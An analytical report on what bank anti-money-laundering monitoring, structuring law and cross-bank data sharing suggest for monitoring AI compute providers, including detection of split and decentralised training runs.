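A signed statement can also make lying riskier. The researchers, for example, sent emails from invented consultants but would not sign legal documents in false names, because that would have been a crime. With banks they used real names and real companies, since a false written statement to a bank can be fraud. But a criminal with a disposable company has less to lose than an academic, and the courts may be unable to reach a foreign government's agents. Lying to a compute provider may also be only a breach of contract unless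 a law makes it an offence.

A customer's statement is most useful to the provider when the provider's own records can contradict it. A stated purpose of "AI development" would fit almost any job. A better statement might be that the customer will run only inference, on no more than 200 H100s, until the end of June. If the customer then orders 2,000 chips, or telemetry shows weeks of training, the provider can demand an explanation without first showing that the work is dangerous. The provider could also make a false statement grounds for suspending the account.

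Honest customers will sometimes contradict their statements too, because their plans change. The provider should therefore make statements easy to update and remind customers to update them before large orders. An unexplained mismatch after a reminder would be more suspicious than a mismatch with a statement that nobody had looked at for a year.

A false claim about purpose is different, because billing and telemetry can seldom contradict it.

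## Banks' records of alerts, reports and missed crime

Large US banks review about 25 alerts for each suspicious activity report (SAR) they file, and investigators contact the banks about roughly one report in 25. Critics conclude that most of the work is wasted, while defenders reply that investigators use many reports without telling the bank. Neither side knows how much money laundering the banks miss, and compute providers would have the same trouble counting the hidden training runs they missed.

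### From alert to conviction

The best public figures on alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks. The 19 members that took part reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about 4 for every 100 alerts. Among the banks that recorded follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, the median bank received them for 4 per cent of its SARs.

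Multiplying the two percentages gives one inquiry for every 625 alerts, but this is only a rough guide. Banks that record inquiries may differ from those that don't. One SAR can combine several alerts, and some SARs start with a tip from an employee instead of an alert. Many investigators can also read SARs in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the number of inquiries understates how often they use SARs.

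Investigators use a smaller share of currency transaction reports (CTRs), the automatic reports on large cash transactions. The surveyed banks filed more than 5.2 million CTRs in 2017, and those with records received inquiries on an average of 0.44 per cent of their CTRs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4 per cent of the CTRs filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also download the reports to their own systems, where FinCEN does not track their use.

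FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) nationwide, about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million currency transaction reports for the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million and 20.6 million three years earlier. Casinos, money transfer firms and others file many of the SARs. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 2.6 million of the 4.7 million SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a trade magazine. Ten institutions filed about 45 per cent of that year's SARs, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

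GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) lists between 819 and 1,204 guilty outcomes a year from 2018 to 2022 for defendants charged under federal money laundering laws. In 2022 there were 971, or one for every 4,400 suspicious activity reports filed.

That ratio is a poor measure of success. Investigators also use SARs in drug, tax and fraud cases that involve no laundering charge, a conviction may come years after the report, and a single case can draw on hundreds of reports. In the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards, investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports, an average of 437 per case. The average for ordinary cases is probably lower, since agencies presumably nominate their best cases. GAO found that nobody has complete figures for the whole federal government, because each agency tracks its own results.

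European figures are based more on opinion. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that only 10 per cent of reports were likely to be of immediate value to an investigation. The authorities stored most of the rest for possible later use. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study estimated that only 1 to 2 per cent were of immediate use. Redhead calls such figures largely "anecdotal 'guesstimates'", because the authorities do not usually trace what happens to a report.

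### Are more than 90 per cent of alerts false?

Companies that sell monitoring software still quote high rates of false alerts in their marketing. ThetaRay (2026), for example, puts the share as high as 90 to 95 per cent. Such claims date back to at least 2010. ACAMS's *The Effectiveness of Transaction Monitoring* (2010), a survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) and a professional body for compliance staff, collected estimates from just over 50 large institutions. More than half thought that 10 per cent or less of their alerts were productive. A few institutions reported rates above 50 per cent, which raised the average to 24 per cent.

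Redhead puts the share of false alerts at about 70 to 95 per cent. His published sources are reports by EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey, firms that advise banks on compliance, and he also interviewed people in the industry. The figures look similar partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What counted as a useful alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| ACAMS, 2010 | Worth investigating, whatever the result | 24% on average; 10% or less at over half of institutions |
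| EY survey of 2018, cited by Redhead | Led to a report | 0.2% in capital markets, 1% in wealth management, 5% for corporate customers, 14% in retail banking |
| Redhead's interviews, 2020 | Led to a report | Usually 2–10%; two people had seen 20–30% |
| Bank Policy Institute, 2017 data | Reports filed, divided by alerts | 4% |

It is fairly well established that most alerts at large banks do not lead to a report, though the percentage depends on the bank, the type of customer and the definition used. The banks' own analysts decide which alerts are false, and they seldom learn whether they were right. They may have dismissed an alert about a real launderer or reported an honest customer. The evidence therefore does not show that 90 per cent of alerts concern innocent people.

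Banks also use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false. The term usually means the share of innocent cases that are flagged, and by that measure banks' rate is very low. Redhead estimates that banks report less than 0.005 per cent of the transactions they monitor. If 2 to 10 per cent of alerts lead to a report, banks flag at most about 0.25 per cent of transactions. A system can therefore leave more than 99.7 per cent of transactions unflagged and still produce millions of alerts that don't lead to a report.

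Redhead thinks that banks have made the task harder by searching for patterns that resemble laundering, because they do not know what most laundering looks like. He considers departures from a customer's known behaviour easier to notice, though still difficult. The institutions that ACAMS surveyed partly agreed. They rated comparison with a customer's observed past behaviour among the most effective methods, but comparison with a fixed profile of expected behaviour among the least effective. The low rating for fixed profiles matters for customer attestation, which would give compute providers a profile of that kind.

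Employees raise fewer but better alerts. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of staff referrals led to a report, because a cashier or account manager would have already considered the obvious innocent explanations. Several police officers and regulators also found the resulting reports more useful because they contained more detail.

### What monitoring costs

The 19 surveyed banks employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering (AML) compliance and spent about $2.4 billion. That comes to $3,750 for each suspicious activity report (SAR), although the money also paid for identity checks, cash reports and other duties. A specialist at a software company told Redhead that more than 90 per cent of the cost of an alert usually came from handling it rather than producing it.

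Banks and the government disagree about how much time a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes. According to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours per SAR, while a Bank Policy Institute survey found an average of 21.41 hours. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, attributes much of the gap to the official estimate leaving out the time spent reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. The institute lobbies for lighter duties, so it has an interest in a high figure. But an estimate that leaves out the investigation is too low for planning how many analysts a bank needs.

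Small firms bear a heavier burden relative to their size. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks and credit unions whose direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. These costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. GAO did not choose the institutions to represent the industry, so the percentages are only examples. A small firm renting out AI chips might face a similar disadvantage if the law required it to hire analysts and buy monitoring software.

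Redhead estimates that worldwide spending on monitoring and reporting is over $54 billion a year, which is a reasonable guess at the scale. He took a 2020 estimate of all spending on financial crime compliance, $180.9 billion, and applied a 30 per cent share from a study published three years earlier.

### Does the system work?

Ronald Pol, one of the harshest critics of anti-money laundering (AML) policy, calls it "the world's least effective policy experiment". *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) summarises his 2020 argument that authorities seize less than 0.1 per cent of criminal proceeds and that the system costs far more than it recovers. Pol partly blames governments for counting activity, such as the number of reports, instead of results, such as reductions in crime.

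Other estimates of the share recovered are higher but still low. Redhead cites a United Nations study that put it below 1 per cent. Europol's more recent figure for the EU is less than 2 per cent, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The estimates differ so much partly because authorities can count what they seize but have to guess the total amount of criminal money. Common estimates of the money laundered each year range from $800 billion to $2 trillion.

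Jensen and colleagues compared the number of reports per person in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with the average number of laundering convictions over the following years. Countries and years with more reports also had more convictions, although each additional report was associated with a smaller increase. This link remained when they allowed for the size of the police force and the shadow economy, but disappeared when they compared each country only with itself and also removed the general trend over time. Both reports and convictions had risen across Europe, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

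This finding is a serious problem for anyone who measures success by the number of reports. Reports may still be useful, because some countries convicted so few launderers that a modest effect would be hard to detect. Jensen and colleagues also counted only laundering convictions, so they missed any report that helped to convict a drug dealer or recover a fraud victim's savings.

Defenders of the system point to these wider uses. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS-CI) searched the reports in 94 per cent of their cases in fiscal year 2025. Their chief, Guy Ficco, called the reports "often the first signal that something isn't right" (Accounting Today, *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*). In 88.6 per cent of newly opened cases, the main suspect had appeared in at least one report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. That year, FBI agents arrested 5,957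 people linked to suspicious activity reports or currency transaction reports.

The reports are usually not the first signal, though. FinCEN says that 11.7 per cent of IRS-CI's new investigations began with a report, about nine in ten of those with a SAR. In most other cases, investigators already had a suspect and found the reports later. Some of the links between reports and investigations may also be coincidence. Two-thirds of new investigations involved someone named in a CTR, but a shop owner who regularly deposits large amounts of cash will appear in CTRs, honest or not. Measuring the reports' benefit would require knowing how often similar people who are not under investigation appear in them, or how the same investigations would have gone without them.

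Surveys of users provide some better evidence. A GAO survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies found that more than 72 per cent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points or less. FinCEN's own survey is weaker. In it, 91 per cent of those who searched the data considered them valuable, but about 1,400 people responded and FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. Response rates in its 2018 to 2022 surveys were 2 to 10 per cent. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also argues that officials will naturally value information they receive free, regardless of its cost to others.

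Monitoring may also deter criminals from using banks, and these figures don't include launderers who never open an account. But some of those launderers will move their money through cash, property or a less careful bank, and Gao and colleagues describe criminals who seek out lax banks. Michael Levi and Peter Reuter wrote in an older review, quoted by Jensen and colleagues, that the system's success in suppressing crime is "entirely a matter of speculation".

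The defenders have the stronger evidence on how useful the reports are once an investigation has begun, but the critics are right that nobody has shown that the system reduces laundering enough to justify its cost. For compute providers, this supports keeping good records that investigators can search after an incident more than it supports having analysts review large numbers of alerts.

### Why nobody can count the missed cases

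A customer who loses money to fraud usually complains to the bank, which then learns that its software missed something. Laundering has no such victim to complain, and one specialist told Redhead that launderers leave no sign that they were there.

Banks can look for some of the laundering they missed by temporarily lowering an alert limit and having analysts examine the extra transactions. If many are suspicious, the limit was too high. This method finds launderers whose transactions fell just below the limit, but not those who used a type of payment the bank doesn't monitor, or who spread their activity across several banks so that each saw only a small part.

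Banks also have a reason to limit alerts, since each one costs money to review. Redhead notes that FinCEN has fined banks for capping alerts at the number their analysts could handle. A bank that does this may look more efficient, because its costs are lower and perhaps a smaller share of its alerts are false.

TD Bank, the US business of a large Canadian bank, is the best-documented recent example of missed crime. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 to violating the Bank Secrecy Act and conspiring to commit money laundering. According to the US Department of Justice, three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

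**The bank already had most of the information it needed.** It knew who held each account, how much cash came in, where the money went next and when someone withdrew it from a cash machine abroad. But its monitoring software did not cover domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts or most cheques. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank failed to monitor about 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth roughly $18.3 trillion. The Justice Department blamed a policy of keeping the compliance budget flat each year while the bank grew and its risks increased.

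Employees noticed the laundering anyway. The largest network, led by a man named Da Ying Sze, moved more than $470 million, mostly by depositing large amounts of cash at branches into other people's accounts. When a branch employee asked in 2021 how this was not money laundering, a colleague in the back office replied, "oh it 100% is". Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep the transactions going, and the bank failed to name him as the depositor in its cash reports. In another scheme, five employees helped launderers obtain bank cards, which the launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia.

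TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to its regulators and the Justice Department, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. The banking regulator also limited the size of TD's US business. FinCEN reported just over $1.3 billion in civil penalties for fiscal year 2025, so nearly all of that total came from this case.

Better software would have covered the unmonitored transfers and cheques, but that was only part of the problem. Sze's cash was visible on the counter, and people inside the bank understood what it probably was, but no manager would act on their concerns and some of their colleagues were taking bribes. Ordinary performance figures would not have revealed the gap in monitoring, because unmonitored payments produce no false alerts and cost nothing to review.

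### Machine learning in live use

Banks hope to replace fixed rules, such as an alert for every cash deposit in a certain range, with models that learn from past cases. HSBC, which has published some of the most impressive results, worked with Google on a system that gives each customer a risk score based on transactions and account information. When Google launched the product in 2023, the two companies said it had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity at HSBC and cut alerts by more than 60 per cent.

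Such a change would make a large difference to analysts. Suppose the old rules produced 1,000 alerts, of which 40 led to a report. Cutting alerts by 60 per cent would leave 400. If 80 to 160 of those led to a report, the share of useful alerts would rise from 4 per cent to between 20 and 40 per cent.

But HSBC and Google measured these results themselves, and both benefit from favourable results because Google sells the system and HSBC had invested in it. "Confirmed" also means only that the bank's investigators found the activity suspicious, not that a court found anyone guilty. A model that learns from investigators' past decisions may predict very well what they will report but still miss kinds of laundering they have never recognised. The results are therefore good evidence that one bank wasted less work, but much weaker evidence that it catches most launderers.

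In 2021, Redhead found the wider evidence on such reforms "limited and anecdotal, but broadly positive". He cites a 2018 industry survey in which 34 per cent of institutions already used new analytical techniques against money laundering and another 35 per cent were experimenting with them. He expected only gradual improvement, because even an excellent model can analyse only the part of a customer's activity that goes through one bank.

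### What banks learn from their reports

To improve their models, banks need to know which alerts were correct, but they rarely find out. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, says that a bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) typically "hears nothing more". Part of the reason is that, according to a 2022 GAO report covered by the ABA Banking Journal, law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect a case, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones were useful. IRS-CI has since begun a pilot project to give banks more feedback.

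Supervisors have no results to judge, so they look at procedures and quantities. Greg Baer, then head of an association of large banks, complained to the US Senate that bank examiners do not know about a bank's successes and focus on figures such as the number of alerts and SARs (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). An examiner can more easily criticise a bank for a missing report than for an unnecessary one.

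The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, says banks feel they have to file a report whenever a warning sign appears and they cannot fully confirm that the transaction was legitimate, and have therefore gradually lowered the level of suspicion at which they report. It says they also keep adding warning signs to their software, including some that their own data show to be nearly useless. This is the defensive reporting in Takáts's "crying wolf" model, though the banks describing it would benefit from lighter rules.

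### Which of these results apply to compute

The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how common real cases are, so a compute provider's share could be well below the banks' 90 or 95 per cent for very large customers and above it for small fine-tuning jobs. Labelling a broad category of customers "high-risk" does little to narrow the search. The surveyed banks had about 2.36 million customers labelled high-risk in 2017, but at the median bank only about 6 per cent of such customers were the subject of a SAR. A provider that labelled every foreign biology company high-risk would probably find that nearly all of them were doing ordinary research.

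The number of reports per alert depends largely on the law. Compute providers can seldom confirm a customer's purpose, so under the same legal pressure as banks, they might file even more reports just to protect themselves. If the law instead required them to report specific contradictions, such as a customer declaring only inference but training a model for weeks, they would file fewer reports, and investigators would have specific facts to check.

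Follow-up rates depend on how much time investigators have and whether anyone records what they do. Compute providers could start with an advantage over banks, because an authority that received only a few dozen reports a year about very large customers could answer each one. It could state whether the customer had an innocent explanation, and providers could use the answers to correct their alert limits. If the authority received thousands of reports about small customers, it would probably give as little feedback as FinCEN does.

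Anyone monitoring compute would also need to decide what counts as success. Investigators can judge anti-money-laundering monitoring partly by convictions because laundering is a crime, whereas training an undeclared model is usually legal. A compute provider might count an alert as useful if it uncovered a false attestation, a stolen account or a run that the customer should have declared.

Regulators would still not know how many cases a provider missed, but they could measure how much activity it monitors. TD Bank's 92 per cent monitoring gap could be measured from its own systems without identifying any launderers. A compute provider could similarly publish the share of its accelerator-hours for which it collects telemetry and compares it with the customer's declared use. If it rents out half its chips as bare metal and collects no telemetry from them, that share cannot exceed 50 per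 cent, however accurate its classifier is on the other half.

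## Splitting activity to stay below a threshold

Any rule that applies only above a fixed size gives people a reason to stay just below that size. Bank customers have split cash deposits for decades, and AI developers could split training runs similarly. Monitors can often recognise the pattern but can seldom tell from it why somebody split the activity. US tax investigators acted on the pattern alone for years and took millions of dollars from people whose money was apparently lawful.

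### How splitting cash became a crime

Congress required banks to report large cash transactions but did not at first clearly forbid customers from avoiding the reports. Several federal appeal courts did not consider it a crime to split transactions for this purpose, according to *2033. Structuring*, an entry in the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors. Congress made this practice, called structuring, an offence in 1986, mainly to stop people from turning drug money into other forms in small amounts.

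The most important test of the new law involved a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf. In October 1988, he lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino offered to accept a cashier's cheque instead and provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks had the same reporting duty, so Ratzlaf bought several cheques from different banks, each for less than $10,000.

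Ratzlaf admitted he had wanted to avoid the reports, but said the government also had to prove he knew that structuring was illegal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed with him. The law punished only "willful" violations, and the majority did not think structuring was so obviously wrong that anyone who did it must have known it was a crime. They gave the example of a shop owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of $19,000 once, hoping to avoid a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

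Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted asked the courts to reopen theirs. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence in September 1994. Since then, the government has had to prove that a person split transactions, knew that banks report large cash sums and meant to avoid the report. It does not have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from a crime.

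### What investigators found behind the pattern

The change made structuring cases much easier to win, including cases against people who had done nothing else wrong. The evidence comes from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The inspector's staff randomly sampled investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized money mainly because of structuring. All the sampled investigations used civil forfeiture, which lets the government keep property linked to an offence without convicting the owner.

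In 278 investigations, the auditors could establish where the money came from. **In 252 of these (91 per cent), they found no evidence of an illegal source or of any illegal activity besides the structuring.** IRS investigators identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants, petrol stations and shops.

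The 91 per cent figure does not apply to everyone who structures cash. The sample left out criminal forfeitures, where drug dealing and fraud were probably more common. Prosecutors in some areas also encouraged "quick hit" seizures, which investigators could settle by negotiation without spending long on a case. Police forces and other agencies that helped could claim a share of the money, and between late 2011 and September 2015 they received 44 per cent of what the government kept from such seizures. Quick hits and revenue sharing both favoured simple cases over searches for a hidden crime.

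The investigators were fairly good at finding structuring itself. In 141 (62 per cent) of the 229 interviews that the auditors could read, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000. But only 39 owners said they wanted to hide their transactions from the government. Others mentioned bank fees, the bother of filling out forms, personal safety, advice from friends and bank staff, or insurance that limited how much cash they could carry.

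Many of these explanations came too late for the judges who approved the seizures. Of 235 applications for seizure warrants and similar documents, only six contained evidence from an earlier interview with the owner, so the judges saw mostly lists of dates and amounts. The auditors judged 54 owners' explanations realistic, but in 43 of those cases they found no evidence that the investigators had considered them. In 68 of the files, the same person had also made transactions above $10,000, which suggests that avoiding reports was not always a priority.

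The IRS replied, correctly, that the law did not require the money to come from an illegal source, but its own manual described the seizure programme as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises. In October 2014 it had already stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring, except in unusual circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the following year. In 2016 the IRS began writing to about 1,860 owners to tell them they could ask for their money back.

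A compute provider could make the same mistake by assuming that a customer who splits up its jobs must be building something dangerous. The customer may have split them to spread its spending over two budgets, use whichever provider had chips available or protect its work against a breakdown. An investigator should at least ask the customer why it split the jobs before cutting off its access, unless waiting would be dangerous.

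### Less reporting of ordinary cash

US authorities have since told banks to be more selective. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade a report. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a Treasury under secretary said it was inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting structuring by legitimate businesses.

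The guidance did not change the law, and banks must still have a programme for detecting structuring. A bank could still report Marlow Tile, the hypothetical importer that made six deposits of $9,000, because the deposits did not fit its expected business and it could not explain them. Banks should no longer report a restaurant just because it regularly takes in about $9,000 on a Saturday.

Politicians also want to raise the threshold, which dates from the 1970s and has lost real value as prices have risen. A Senate bill covered in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House committee sent its own proposal, the U.S. Congress' *H. R. 1799* (2026), to the full chamber in March 2026. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering higher thresholds and some allowance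 for how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

If the threshold were $30,000, the shop owner in the Supreme Court's example could deposit her $19,000 at once without a cash report. With a higher threshold, some innocent customers would no longer have a reason to split their deposits, though criminals could also deposit more without a report. AI regulators would find it harder to decide whether to raise or lower a threshold, because cheaper computing is a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

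### Adding up a customer's computing jobs

Seferis and Fist designed their method for a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in the former US executive order. They distinguish three forms of compute structuring:

- **Sequential:** a developer divides a training run into stages, each of which continues from the partly trained model that the last one produced.
- **Parallel:** several jobs train copies of the same model at the same time and regularly exchange what they have learned.
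- **Disguised:** a developer makes training look like something else, such as a chat service or a weather simulation.

Their first algorithm screens each job. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise the provider compares the job with limits on total operations, operations per second and bandwidth (the amount of data carried between machines each second). A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potentially training. The provider can ignore a job below all three.

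The second algorithm looks for jobs that may belong together. For every period in which the customer was active, the provider:

1. collects the customer's jobs that were training or potentially training
2. adds up those that ran one after another
3. adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data
4. adds the two groups together.

After each addition, the provider compares the total operations and the average speed with the limits. If either exceeds its limit, someone inspects the customer.

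The law sets the limit on total operations. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that training a leading model would take at least three or four years, by which time other models would have overtaken it. They would base the data limit on a model's size multiplied by the number of times it is updated in training, then reduce that figure by a "few orders of magnitude" as a safety margin.

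Suppose a customer runs three jobs at once, each on 600 H100 chips from a different provider. The speed limit is about 1.06 × 10^18 operations a second, the average rate that would reach 10^26 operations in exactly three years. The providers count what the chips could do at full speed.

| | Each job | All three | Limit for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5.9 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1.06 × 10^18 |
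| Operations after 90 days | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

Each job exceeds the 10^24 operations that Seferis and Fist suggest for the first screening, so all three count as potentially training. The algorithm then checks whether they exchange enough data to be parts of one run. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set of changes is 400 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Sending it 100,000 times would produce 40,000 terabytes of traffic, and dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of 40 terabytes. If the jobs exchanged 60 terabytes, the algorithm would add them together and flag the customer for its speed, although the customer had used only 14 per cent of the permitted total.

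A customer that stays below the speed limit needs more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, so adding up jobs over time will rarely catch anyone who has not already broken that limit. The limit is so strict that about 1,070 H100s, which together rent for roughly $40,000 to $80,000 a day, exceed it on their first day. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, enough for more than 14,000 customers of that size. The real number must be much lower because a few companies use a large part of the stock, but the rule would still flag many firms that could not train a leading model.

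Seferis and Fist could raise the limit. They assume a developer would accept a training run of up to 18 months, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. A limit based on nine months would allow about 4,300 H100s, four times as many. However, someone trying to avoid regulators might accept a slower run than a company racing its competitors.

Ordinary developers would also trigger the alarm, because final training runs are only a small part of their research computing. Their experiments together might exceed the legal threshold even if no single run came close to it. A long series of training jobs is normal for an AI company, so a cloud provider can't treat it as unusual, as a bank can with repeated $9,500 deposits.

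### How well the assumptions hold

The method works best against disguised training. Seferis and Fist point out that a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training needs. A provider that counts rented chips would not have to recognise the training at all. This is an advantage because the best-informed evaders in laboratory tests hid up to 57 per cent of their training from a classifier. The argument is weaker for bandwidth, since newer training methods reduce the traffic between machines.

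It is reasonable to assume that billing records are honest unless the provider is helping its customer evade the threshold. To check for this, a regulator could compare the records with the provider's chip purchases and electricity bills, which would be harder to falsify consistently.

The assumption about customer identifiers is more doubtful. The second algorithm adds up one customer's jobs at a time, so if three companies with the same hidden owner each rent chips, the provider gets three separate totals. To protect privacy, Seferis and Fist suggest that providers share coded identifiers instead of legal names, but the codes would solve this problem only if they were based on the real owner. Providers would have trouble identifying that owner now that most US ownership reporting has ended. Providers in different countries would also have to use the same system, which Seferis and Fist regard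 as the main political obstacle.

They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. This may be true of a complete run in one place, but a provider needs much less hardware to host part of a run. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so a state trying to break an international agreement might use many of them. Inspectors would then have to monitor fairly small data centres as well as the well-known ones.

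Large companies already train across several sites for ordinary reasons. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists Google's Gemini among several leading models trained on chips from more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives one reason companies do this, which is that they can build near several power plants with spare capacity instead of finding several gigawatts in one place. Data leaving a training job is therefore no longer a reliable warning sign for the largest developers, although Seferis and Fist treat it as suspicious because training normally needs no contact with the outside world.

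### Training over the internet

Whether a provider could spot a parallel run depends on how much data the parts of the run exchange. In ordinary training, the machines share their changes to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections. When Seferis and Fist wrote, researchers had trained models of up to about a billion weights on four separate servers with 500 times less traffic. Seferis and Fist argued that even with a reduction of 1,000 times or more, training a leading model would still produce enough traffic to detect. They also doubted that the technique would work at a much larger scale.

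It has since worked at a much larger scale. In June 2025, *DiLoCoX* reported training a model with 107 billion weights over connections of one gigabit per second, a speed available to many homes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, then trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run, and participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

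Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps before sharing an update. It then selected the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096, rounded them to two bits each and kept the remainder to add to later updates. This made each update about 146 times smaller, down from 288 gigabytes to about two. Because participants also shared updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. At 60 megabits a second, which Epoch AI considers a typical home upload speed, sending one update takes less than five minutes.

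The training lasted at least 110,000 steps, so a participant that stayed throughout sent roughly 7 terabytes. By the example's formula, the limit for a model of this size would be about 32 terabytes, and any two participants exchanged less than half of that limit. But each participant also had to download everyone else's updates, roughly 180 terabytes over the whole run. **The assumption of heavy traffic therefore still holds for a job's total traffic, but no longer for the traffic between two jobs.** A provider could count the total instead, but it would also flag customers who move large backups or video collections.

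The model was competitive with Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models differed in data and training methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the result does not show that training over the internet can produce a leading model.

The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, around 1/200 of the 10^26 threshold. The network that carried it out was the largest open one Epoch AI found, and it was performing 9 × 10^17 operations a second in December 2025. At that speed, it would take three and a half years to reach 10^26, so the network was just slow enough to count as safe by Seferis and Fist's standard.

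That may not last, because the computing used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If the trend continued from Covenant-72B, such a run would pass 10^26 operations around the start of 2028. Frontier training runs are also growing, though more slowly, and Epoch AI does not expect decentralised projects to catch up this decade. It thinks the techniques could work at frontier scale but doubts the projects could gather enough chips. Training on many separate machines is also less efficient, and a rough extrapolation suggests 10,000 of them would need six times as much computing as one large cluster to get the same result.

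These projects also recruit participants publicly, which a secret project could not easily do. A developer that wanted to hide would have to control or rent the hardware itself, and so leave invoices with several providers. Compute providers are less likely to notice a run on people's own machines. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 participants, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. The run took only about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, but a provider's records would have shown little or nothing of it. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training limits which models a government can regulate by watching large data centres.

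### Combining records from several institutions

Each bank that sold Ratzlaf a cheque saw one transaction below $10,000. US law defines structuring to include transactions at several banks over several days, but a bank usually sees only its own part. The three providers in the example would have the same problem, because no single job exceeds the speed limit. Someone has to combine the records to detect the splitting, and banks have tried several ways of doing this.

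Project Aurora tested the idea on simulated payments. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, ran the project and published its first results in 2023. Joint analysis found up to three times as many complex laundering schemes as banks found separately, with up to 80 per cent fewer false alarms. These are the best results, and they come from artificial data in which the researchers knew who was guilty, so real banks should expect smaller gains. The results still support the argument that some patterns are visible only when banks combine their records.

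Singapore has a more limited system in operation. Its central bank launched COSMIC, a platform for sharing information about suspicious customers, with six large banks in April 2024. The first phase was voluntary and focused on the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and payments linked to weapons of mass destruction. A bank can ask another bank about a customer, or alert it to one, only if the customer shows enough warning signs. This requirement protects most customers' privacy, but it means COSMIC would be unlikely to help if a customer's behaviour looked ordinary at every bank.

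Five Dutch banks went further in 2020 and founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL). They sent it payment data with names replaced by codes, and it searched the combined data for unusual patterns across banks. It then alerted the banks involved, which investigated their own customers. This could reveal a scheme that no single bank had found suspicious, but it also required analysing the payments of many innocent customers. The Dutch data protection authority warned that plans to extend joint monitoring would amount to mass surveillance.

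The banks decided in 2024 to wind TMNL down because new EU anti-money-laundering rules left too little room for pooling data on this scale. The rules allow banks to share information in partnerships, but mainly about customers who already present a higher risk. The closure therefore does not show that the technique had failed.

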